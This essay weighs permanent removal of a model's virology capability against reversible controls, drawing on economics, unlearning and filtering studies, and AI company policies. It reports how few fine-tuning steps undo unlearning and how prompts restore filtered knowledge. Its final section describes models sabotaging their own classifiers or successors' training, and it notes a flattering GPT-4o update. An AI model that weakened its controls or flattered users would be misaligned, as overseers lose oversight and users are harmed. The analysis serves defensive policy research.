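Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) find a related condition for risks that grow with exposure, such as asbestos. Expected scientific progress justifies more prevention today only if the decision-maker is prudent enough. Prudence here means the tendency to save more when the future is less certain. In one class of their models, the measure of prudence must be more than twice the measure of risk aversion.

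Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the effect holds more widely than earlier work suggested. They say the condition on prudence from Gollier and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may hold even where the condition fails. They also re-examine Epstein's example of a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product. The firm can hire workers later but cannot change the number of machines. Expecting better information sometimes leads it to order more machines and sometimes fewer, which Epstein took as ambiguous. Narain and colleagues find the usual definitions of flexibility too narrow for this case and instead measure it by the range of output the firm can still produce. A small stock of machines leaves the widest range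 if workers can easily replace machines, and a large stock does if they can't. In both cases, a firm that expects to learn more moves towards the more flexible choice.

This defence works, but it depends on first deciding which future choices count. Keeping the model's virology knowledge behind controls means it can be used later, while removing it before any theft preserves the chance that no attacker ever gets a copy. Counting only the first as "flexibility" would decide the argument in favour of controls by definition.

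Narain and colleagues accept that the savings example is a real failure. In their simulations, the failure is caused by a consumer's unwillingness to trade benefits in one period against benefits in another, and risk aversion alone does not produce it. They regard this as a special case because analysts normally add up the benefits of an investment over time, as the worked example above does. Adding them up is reasonable for small gains and losses, but harder to defend when one of the periods might contain a pandemic.

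### The cost of a wrong removal

The second argument for reversible measures is that mistaken removal can harm people whose work protects others. In the worked example, the capability has a 0.7 chance of being safe, and removing it if it is safe loses a benefit of 20. Some of that loss falls on groups such as vaccine researchers and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, which need to recognise dangerous sequences. The lost benefit may therefore include protection against the harm the developer fears. Imprecise removal can add to the loss by weakening the model's other biology capabilities.

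Wrongly removing a capability is also harder to notice than wrongly refusing a request. When a classifier blocks a request from a vaccine laboratory, the laboratory sees the refusal and can complain, and the developer has a record of it. After a removal, the model may give poor answers about viruses. The researchers could easily conclude that AI models are bad at virology and stop asking, so the developer receives no complaint that might lead it to reconsider.

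The case for reversible controls depends on what else people can use. If the laboratories could get 80% of the benefit from another model or from human experts, the capability would be worth only 2 per period to them. If attackers had no such alternative, controlling the capability now and deciding later would be worth −5.6 even without theft, so the developer should remove the capability.

Now suppose that attackers can also find 80% of what they need elsewhere. The harm that this model adds falls from 300 to 60, and controlling now and deciding later is worth 1.6, which is a fifth of the original 8 but still better than removal. Other sources therefore weaken the case for keeping a capability only when they help lawful users more than attackers. That may well be true of a general chatbot, because a professional virologist can ask colleagues for help and an amateur attacker usually can't.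 It is less likely if another company has already published a model with similar knowledge.

### Evidence from a capability in use

The last argument is that developers can gather evidence about a capability's dangers by observing it, but not once they have removed it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that restates Collingridge's dilemma, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. A developer that keeps the virology capability can see what customers ask for, which attacks get past the classifier and how often the classifier blocks legitimate work.

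Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whatever the planner did. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. An AI developer's learning is only partly independent. The developer can study published research and incidents involving other companies' models, but to find out what its own model can do with virology, it needs a copy that still has the capability.

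If the developer could learn only while customers used the model, suspending it would leave the developer knowing no more in the second period than it did at the start. Suspension would then be worth only 1, compared with 7 with independent learning.

The same reasoning can favour an irreversible step. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers cases where only an irreversible commitment yields new information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as its example. The irreversibility effect can then disappear, because waiting would reveal nothing new. Publishing a model's weights is similar, because a developer can learn some things about how people modify and misuse an open-weight model only by releasing one. But if the developer learns that the release was a mistake, it can no longer use that knowledge to protect the released model.

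Monitoring can also provide less information than it seems to. Suppose the developer runs no tests and waits to see whether the controls fail. Even if the capability is dangerous, there is a 90% chance of no failure in the first period, so a period without failure lowers the estimated chance of danger only from 0.30 to about 0.28. The developer would then keep the capability unless a disaster had already happened. Waiting this way is worth 2.6 without the theft risk, barely more than ignoring the evidence. With the theft risk, it is worth −1.9, and immediate removal would be better.

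Evidence is more useful when it can change the decision before a disaster. The developer can examine blocked requests for signs of skilled attackers, or hire virologists to test whether the model's answers would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The virologists' test needs no customers, so the developer can run it while the service is suspended. If such tests are right 80% of the time, suspension is worth 4.4 when nobody can steal the stored weights, compared with 0.9 for keeping the service running with the same tests and the original risk of theft.

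## Can a capability be removed for good?

The worked example valued removal at zero, assuming that it works completely and lasts. Experiments give little support for this when the method is unlearning, because a few steps of fine-tuning can usually undo it. Data filtering has withstood much heavier attacks, but the published tests used fairly small models, and an attacker can get around the filtering by giving the model the missing knowledge.

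### Hidden or gone

A model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, explain the difference with a simple question: was the World Health Organization founded in 1948 or 1949? The answer is 1948. If unlearning has really removed this fact, the weights should look no different from those of a model trained in a world where the answer was 1949. In symbols, removal is complete if

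I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the true answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that the model knows and that can't be guessed from one another, such as the dates of different events, and apply unlearning to all of them. Then they retrain the model on most of the facts (T) and test it on the rest (V). If the score on V recovers, the model must still have held those facts after unlearning, because retraining on T couldn't have taught them.

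They ran the test mainly on the open-weight model Llama 3 8B, using 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts were dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons-related knowledge. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain set, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disturbs the model's activations on harmful text and preserves them on other text.

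For every unlearning method, retraining on T brought the score on V back to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This counts only versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, retraining still recovered the dates that RMU was meant to remove.

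Facts a model had learned late were easier to erase. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on randomly generated birthdays and then unlearned them, and with two of the three methods the recovery rate stayed below 35%. Researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught the model will therefore tend to overestimate how well it works. A general-purpose model learns virology during pre-training, and knowledge learned at that stage has proved much harder to erase.

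### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to try to remove dual-use biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and saved eight versions of the model for each method. They added one model from an earlier project, for a total of 65. Of their eleven attacks, five searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back, and six tampered with the model by altering its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

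The table shows the best version from five of the methods. The biology score is accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. The conversation score comes from MT-Bench, a test of longer written answers.

| Method | Biology score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
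| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, withstands prompt attacks far better than it withstands tampering. The method trains the model so that harmful text sends its activations in unrelated directions. It cut the biology score to the level of guessing and barely affected conversation. The best prompt attack raised the score by only two points, but tampering raised it by 40.

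No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. With six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the biology score by more than 25 points. That is far too little text to teach a model biology, so most of the knowledge must have been there already. Some of the gain could come from recovered skill at multiple-choice tests, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions. But that strategy alone can't explain scores of 57% to 71%.

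Tamper Attack Resistance, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, was the only method that withstood attack. But it left the model barely able to hold a conversation, so it offers little advantage over deleting the model. Gradient difference did as much damage and still failed to remove the biology knowledge.

### Keeping the knowledge out

Data filtering avoids having to find knowledge that training has already spread through the weights. O'Brien and colleagues designed a filter with two stages. Software first checks each document against a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two listed terms and pass straight through. The rest go to a classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, that judges whether the text concerns the unwanted subject or only shares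 its vocabulary. Because the classifier reads so little of the data, it needed about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The final training stage used the last 50 billion tokens, which had a higher share of instructional and specialised material.

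The stricter filter used only the word list and discarded every document it flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the finishing stage. The milder filter did the same in the main stage but added the classifier in the finishing stage, which cut the discarded share there to about 5%. The word list therefore accounted for most of the removal under both filters, so the experiment shows less about the classifier, which was meant to keep documents about ordinary biology.

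The filtered models performed at chance level when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense did not measurably drop.

To restore the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents, going through them twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, which the researchers estimated was more than ten times that of models protected by methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

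O'Brien and colleagues concede that the attack took little computing power in absolute terms. It ran for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run several thousand at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and they note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. But the documents used in the attack are largely biology papers, so much of that money presumably went to experts who selected documents and wrote questions. An attacker with some training in virology could do part of that work without hiring anyone.

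Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Their explanation, which is a plausible guess, is that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, whereas scientific detail comes from a small share of the documents.

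They also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on deliberately false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the multiple-choice test.

### Handing the knowledge back

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made up for some of this weakness, because it left models poor at using a biology passage even when the passage contained the answer. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected the models against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no defence the team tested withstood an attacker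 who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that this may matter less than it seems, because someone who can find the right passage with a search tool can read it without the model's help. Their argument is good when the user needs a single fact, but weaker when the work draws on dozens of papers, which a reader without training might need the model to understand. The experiment didn't test that kind of work, since the answer to each question was in one abstract.

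### Larger models and finer filters

*Deep Ignorance* used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it matters how model size affects filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models spanning a hundredfold range of sizes, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical tokens and left the rest of each document in place. The filter worked better as the models grew, and it slowed the largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in training computation.

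That result is encouraging, but the factor of 7,000 applies to a model learning medicine from data with the medical parts removed. An attacker trying to restore the capability would fine-tune on text that still had those parts, so the effort required would be different.

*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression. Ordinary training uses text with medical material filtered out, while extra updates push the model away from medical knowledge. According to the paper, suppression alone may fail in a larger model. If medical text stays in the ordinary training data, the two kinds of training work against each other, and the model may have enough capacity to retain the medical knowledge anyway.

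In the *DETER* experiments, suppressing whole documents made medical knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning, while suppressing only the medical tokens confined the effect more closely to that knowledge. The largest models tested had about one billion parameters, and *DETER* does not claim that the trend continues in larger models or in truly hazardous subjects.

Evidence from the largest models is harder to find. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pre-training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

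### Models that learn from DNA

Biologists have already relied on data filtering in Evo 2, an open-weight model that learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from about nine trillion letters of genetic data. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made the model worse at modeling human viruses and weakened the predictions others could get from it.

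In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tried to restore the missing ability in the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They fine-tuned the model on most of the species in a viral genus and tested it on a species they had left out. Within 50 steps, it predicted that species about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it was originally trained on, as measured by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts a sequence. This took 0.72 GPU-hours, or about 43 minutes on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

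Recovery across larger evolutionary distances was much harder. When the researchers held out a whole genus, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20% in one viral family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another. A filter's durability therefore depends on how closely the attacker's data resembles what the attacker wants to learn.

Evo 2 retained some information about viruses that had been filtered out of its training data. Wei and colleagues fitted a linear probe to its activations, using 37 records of how lethal influenza viruses were in mice. On the remaining records, the probe's predictions had a correlation of up to 0.46 with the measured values, without any fine-tuning of Evo 2. The best result from a text model that had not trained on DNA was much lower. Evo 2 had apparently learned patterns from other genomes that also applied to these viruses.

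These abilities are still weak. Fine-tuning Evo 2 for 2,000 steps, or about 29 GPU-hours, raised the correlation between its predictions of mutation effects and laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16. A protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses had a similar score, but both scores are low. Wei and colleagues do not consider Evo 2 readily exploitable.

Black, Hanke and colleagues also found a partial recovery in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025). They fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 human-infecting viruses, then tested how well it could predict which mutations would help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.59, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. The fine-tuned model also predicted 12 unseen viral genomes slightly better than a control model fine-tuned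 on viruses that infect bacteria, but the difference was not statistically significant.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reasonably concludes from both studies that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them when the data are public and the model is open-weight. Fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill, but coding agents can write and run much of the software involved, which may reduce the need for both.

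One way to make a filter last longer is to restrict the data that would undo it. Jassi Pannu, who worked on the study by Black and colleagues, proposes this in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). She wants legitimate researchers to have access to the most sensitive viral data but objects to posting it for anonymous download. If data is the attacker's scarcest resource, restricting it could add more protection than a better filter, though it can't recall data that people have already copied.

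### How to test a claim of removal

A developer that claims to have removed virology knowledge from a model should say whether it means the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach. Deeb and Roger recommend this because the two claims need different tests.

Prompts are a poor test of whether the knowledge is gone. Che and colleagues point out that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so no search can cover them. Fine-tuning gives a more cautious estimate of how much knowledge could be recovered, even for a closed model whose customers can only send prompts. In their experiments, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning restored at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack in 64 of 65 models. It also matched or beat private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in 60 of the 65.

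The result also needs a comparison, because a model that relearns virology in 500 steps may have kept the knowledge or may just learn quickly. Deeb and Roger avoid this confusion by testing the model on facts that the retraining can't have taught it. Their method works for separate facts but not for skills, because nobody can split the ability to write code into independent halves, one for retraining and one for testing. For a skill, the developer can instead run the same fine-tuning on a similar model that never learned it. The filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* are useful for this. If the unlearned model regains the skill much faster than the filtered model learns it, the unlearning mostly hid the skill.

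The attackers must also try hard. The unlearning method RepNoise was meant to resist fine-tuning, but Deeb and Roger tried many learning rates and training lengths and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Probes can also mislead. They found hidden signals in Evo 2, but they fail to detect knowledge that a well-chosen prompt can still draw out of RMU models. A thorough test would combine all of these methods and also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, both before and after fine-tuning.

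Even then, a failed recovery proves less than a successful one. Let R be the attacker's reversal requirement, expressed as the cost of the cheapest attack that works:

R = min over all attacks a of cost(a).

If a tester recovers the capability using resources c, R is at most c. If the tester fails after using resources b, that attack needs more than b. This is a lower bound on durability against that attack but not on R, because another kind of attack may need less. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but an abstract in the prompt let them answer questions without any fine-tuning. Testers who report a failed recovery should therefore name the kind of attack as well as the resources used.

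The choice of score also matters, because a vaccine designer needs a model that is usually right, while an attacker may be content with one success in many attempts. Black and colleagues warn that a model with poor average predictions might still occasionally produce a dangerous design. They propose tests designed to rule out harm, which would need to be sensitive enough to catch rare successes, but nobody has yet settled how to run them.

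### Entanglement

Harmful and useful knowledge are entangled when a developer can't reduce one without reducing the other.

A sample question in WMDP's biology test is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist needs to know. The questions about immune escape are similar, because a list of mutations that help a virus escape antibodies is useful for designing either a vaccine that accounts for them or a virus that has them.

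*Deep Ignorance* reports no loss of unrelated abilities, but this finding is narrower than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to check that harmless biology had survived the filter. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. That is reasonable for their experiment, but it means the test did not cover the vaccine laboratory's own field.

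Some entanglement between harmful and useful capabilities comes from crude filtering. A filter that discards whole documents also loses their harmless paragraphs. Rathi and Radford removed only the medical tokens and got the same reduction in medical ability as document filtering, with less damage to other abilities. Better filters should keep reducing this loss, but they can't help when the same fact has both harmful and useful applications. Black and colleagues accept that limiting what a model can do with viruses may slow vaccine design during a pandemic, when speed matters most.

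Dangerous knowledge can also be hard to remove because it is entangled with useful knowledge. Evo 2 retained some ability to predict how deadly influenza viruses are because it was trained on so many other genomes. A developer could weaken that ability further by excluding more genomes from the training data, but this would make the model worse at biology in general.

### Permanence as a price

None of these experiments shows a capability permanently removed from a useful model, but the amount of training needed to restore it varies. After most forms of unlearning, someone with the weights can restore it with a few steps of fine-tuning. After filtering, restoring it can take more than 300 million tokens of relevant text and 34 GPU-hours, or under one GPU-hour if the attacker has material closely related to what was filtered out.

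Unlearning is cheap to reverse, which changes the earlier calculation. Suppose the developer unlearns virology at the start and a thief steals the weights with the same 0.1 chance as before. If the thief can cheaply restore the capability, the expected loss is the same 4.5 units as under controlled use. But the developer has also given up the benefits, so removal is now worth −4.5, compared with 3.5 for controlling the capability and deciding later. Unlearning may still be useful as an extra obstacle for customers who can only send prompts, but as protection against theft it is a poor substitute for keeping the capability and guarding the weights.

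Filtering the training data can justify its cost if it makes the missing knowledge expensive for a thief to restore. A developer that changes its mind faces much of the same expense. It can reverse unlearning by loading an earlier checkpoint, but a model filtered from the start has no earlier version trained on the virology. The developer has the discarded documents and far more computing power than most attackers, so it could restore the knowledge with further training. If this works no better than it did in *Deep Ignorance*, the developer may have to repeat pre-training.

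A developer that still controls the model's weights may have an easier way to serve the vaccine laboratory. A filtered model can use information it is given in a prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting it to a database of dual-use material for trusted users only. The developer could withdraw that access at any time without changing the weights. It is still unknown whether a model that was never trained on virology can use such a database as well as one that was.

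## What can permanence do that a reversible control cannot?

Reversible controls depend on the developer. A private virology database for trusted users, for example, works only while the developer runs the servers and chooses to keep everyone else out. Such controls can fail if somebody else gets the weights, if the developer gives in to pressure, or if the model itself helps to weaken them. A capability removal that lasted would still work in all these cases.

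### Once the copies are out

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, makes the same point about open-weight models in general.

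According to Casper and colleagues, users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and altered versions of open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers may never find out how much harm these altered models do.

Before publishing the virology model, a developer can offer limited access and watch for unexpected uses, as Casper and colleagues recommend. But if the developer learns that the model's virology knowledge is dangerous, removing it may require a new training run on filtered data, which could delay the release by months.

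Even then, the filter may not work. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. They suggest that filters last longer when they cover a whole field of science rather than a niche topic. If that is right, the developer may have to filter out a good deal of ordinary biology to keep the dangerous virology out.

A closed model's weights can also be stolen. RAND, an American research institute, grades the security of model weights in levels, and the highest, SL5, should stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic (2026), announcing a new version of its safety policy, quotes RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of that policy, sees no plausible way for the company to secure its weights against state-backed attackers within about two years,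 unless it pauses development or accepts limits that would slow it about as much.

Theft by a state is a serious problem for any plan that relies on custody, but permanent removal may not solve it. A state that can steal a model from a well-guarded AI company probably also has the virologists, data and computing power to restore what the developer removed. Removal would do more to stop people who get the model later, if the thieves sell or leak it, because many of them would lack those resources.

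The value of removal also depends on what else people can download. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared countries instead, saying that Chinese models were generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

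Suppose that open-weight models match a closed model's virology capability L months after its launch, and that a thief copies the closed model m months after launch. Removing the capability before the theft only delays the thief's access to it, by at most L − m months. If the lag is nine months and the theft happens after three, the delay is at most six months, which could be long enough for companies that make synthetic DNA to improve their screening.

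The gain lasts longer if the developers of open-weight models also remove the virology. The custody argument is therefore strongest for a developer about to publish a model more capable than any already available for download, since leaving the virology in would give everyone the capability at once.

### Being unable to give in

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up an option. In one of his examples, a house buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. If the seller knows the buyer would lose a large sum by going higher, the seller has to accept that price or lose the sale.

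A developer that can switch off a classifier can be pressured to do so. A large customer might threaten to leave, a government might demand access for its own laboratories, or a criminal might blackmail an employee. Suppose a customer would gain 50 units from unrestricted access to a model's virology capability and would have to spend 5 units lobbying for it. Lobbying is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of success. A developer known for being strict might reduce the chance below 10%, but if the capability has really been removed, the chance is zero and nobody has a reason to lobby.

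This only works if the customer knows that the developer can't give in. Schelling's buyer can show the seller his bet, but a developer will struggle to prove that its model lacks a capability. A developer that has kept an earlier checkpoint can still give in, and an outsider who suspects it has one will keep pushing.

The developer can also train another model, and a customer that can't get virology from this year's model can press for it in next year's. Removal still helps, because including virology in a new model takes months and involves many staff, some of whom may object, whereas one manager might be able to loosen a classifier in an afternoon.

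### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies more often try to bind themselves with promises. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures.

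This promise had an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

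Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans include keeping its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers. Security strong enough to stop state-level thieves is now only a recommendation.

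Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

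The policy's main justification is a collective action problem. If one company pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious company can no longer do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

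Anthropic also found its thresholds too ambiguous to serve as triggers. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing these tests wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic adds that governments have been slow to act on AI safety, and that a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

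Karnofsky gives another reason, which is a problem for anyone who wants a binding commitment. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally, at great cost. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he disliked the incentive. A rule that required Anthropic to permanently remove a model's virology knowledge after a bad test result would put the same pressure on whoever ran the test.

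The episode supports the argument for permanence in one way. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, so the company withdrew its promise before it became hard to keep. Anthropic could do this because it had written the policy and could change it. If it had instead filtered virology out of a model, a policy change could not have restored that knowledge.

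But the same episode shows why a company might want to be able to change its mind. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if the people who made it predicted the future well, and harder to do the right thing if they didn't. In his view, Anthropic's thresholds assumed a clear line between safe and dangerous models, which the company never found. A permanent measure based on the same assumption would have preserved the mistake.

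Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They think it is better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to maintain a promise it won't follow, and they already doubted that it would pause. They also point out that a pause would have credibly signaled that the company considered the risk serious, while a published report of the same risk won't cause as much alarm. Some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar safety frameworks may also now weaken theirs.

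Anthropic has since slowed down without a binding pledge. Its policy history lists an April 2026 clarification that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). In November it delayed training its next model until January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its models' weights. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

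This is some evidence that a company can restrain itself without binding itself. But it is a fairly easy case, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, its shares jumped on the news. The commitment argument concerns cases where investors and customers oppose restraint, so a delay that investors welcomed can't test it.

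Anthropic's non-binding goals have a similar record. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October it completed an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months before its target date. This took real work but did not require the company to hold back a product. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic alone would decide whether that condition had been met.

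### The precedent of nuclear disarmament

Governments have treated irreversibility as a goal in nuclear disarmament. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges its members to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament. At the 2000 review conference, members agreed that the principle of irreversibility should apply to nuclear disarmament and arms reductions. In 2010 they endorsed the principle again, along with verifiability and transparency.

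In arms control, "irreversible" means slow and expensive to undo. A state that takes warheads off its missiles and stores them can put them back fairly quickly. If it dismantles the warheads and dilutes their uranium, it has to enrich uranium again before it can rebuild them. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into fuel for American power stations. Russia still knew how to make bombs, but it could no longer use that uranium in one.

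Legal promises are easier to undo than physical steps. An NPT member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The physical steps matter because they give other states time to notice and respond if a government changes its mind. Permanently removing an AI capability could provide similar time. If the developer of the virology model had to repeat months of training to restore the capability, regulators and the developer's own staff would have longer to object.

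The comparison with nuclear disarmament is weaker for knowledge. A government that disarms still knows how to design a bomb, but to build one it also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which it can make only in specialised plants. Restoring a model's knowledge of virology may take only published papers and modest computing power. Pre-training a leading model is closer to enriching uranium because it requires large data centres. A removal that forced a developer to repeat pre-training would therefore be much closer to nuclear disarmament than one that a few GPU-hours could undo.

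AI models are also much easier to copy than warheads. A state that destroys one of its hundred warheads has 99 left, but a developer that deletes one of a hundred copies of its model is just as capable as before and can replace the missing copy in minutes. Nuclear disarmament can proceed in stages, with each side giving up some weapons and watching what the other does, whereas removing a capability from AI models achieves little against an attacker who can still find one unaltered copy.

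The destruction of model weights is also harder to observe than the destruction of weapons. Inspectors can count missile silos and watch workers cut up a bomber, but they can't tell from watching someone delete a file whether a backup exists elsewhere. They would need to know every place where the weights had been, and Casper and colleagues warn that even the public spread of open-weight models is difficult to track. Even if an inspector tested the model on a company's servers and found that it had lost its virology knowledge, the company could have another model that still has it.

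Disarmament agreements are also usually reciprocal. A state gives up weapons partly because its rival does too, while a developer that unilaterally removes virology knowledge from its models gets nothing from its competitors in return. Anthropic's new policy is closer to arms control than its old one in this respect, because one of its promises to delay depends on strong evidence that competitors have also contained the risk. The company may never get that evidence without something like inspections.

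### When the model can weaken the control

A capable model might also weaken its own controls, either because of flaws in its training or because somebody has directed it to. Refusal training is the most vulnerable to this because it works only if the model keeps refusing. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can't use it, however its behavior changes.

Anthropic's policy describes a broader version of this risk, which it calls "high-stakes sabotage". It concerns models that are heavily relied on, have access to sensitive systems and can pursue goals with some independence. The policy says this is most likely to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. For example, a model that helps write a classifier could leave a gap in it.

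Even a short gap like this can allow permanent damage. The operator can repair the classifier after finding the problem, but by then the model may have altered its successor or helped someone copy the weights. The policy therefore treats sabotage as irreversible mainly when nobody notices it in time.

Controls that don't need the model's cooperation, such as identity checks and suspension, are part of the answer. The policy also recommends dividing up access inside the company, reviewing code and monitoring models as they work. Scripps News reports that in November, Anthropic added a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait gives staff time to examine the model before it can affect its successors, and the company can change its length as it learns more.

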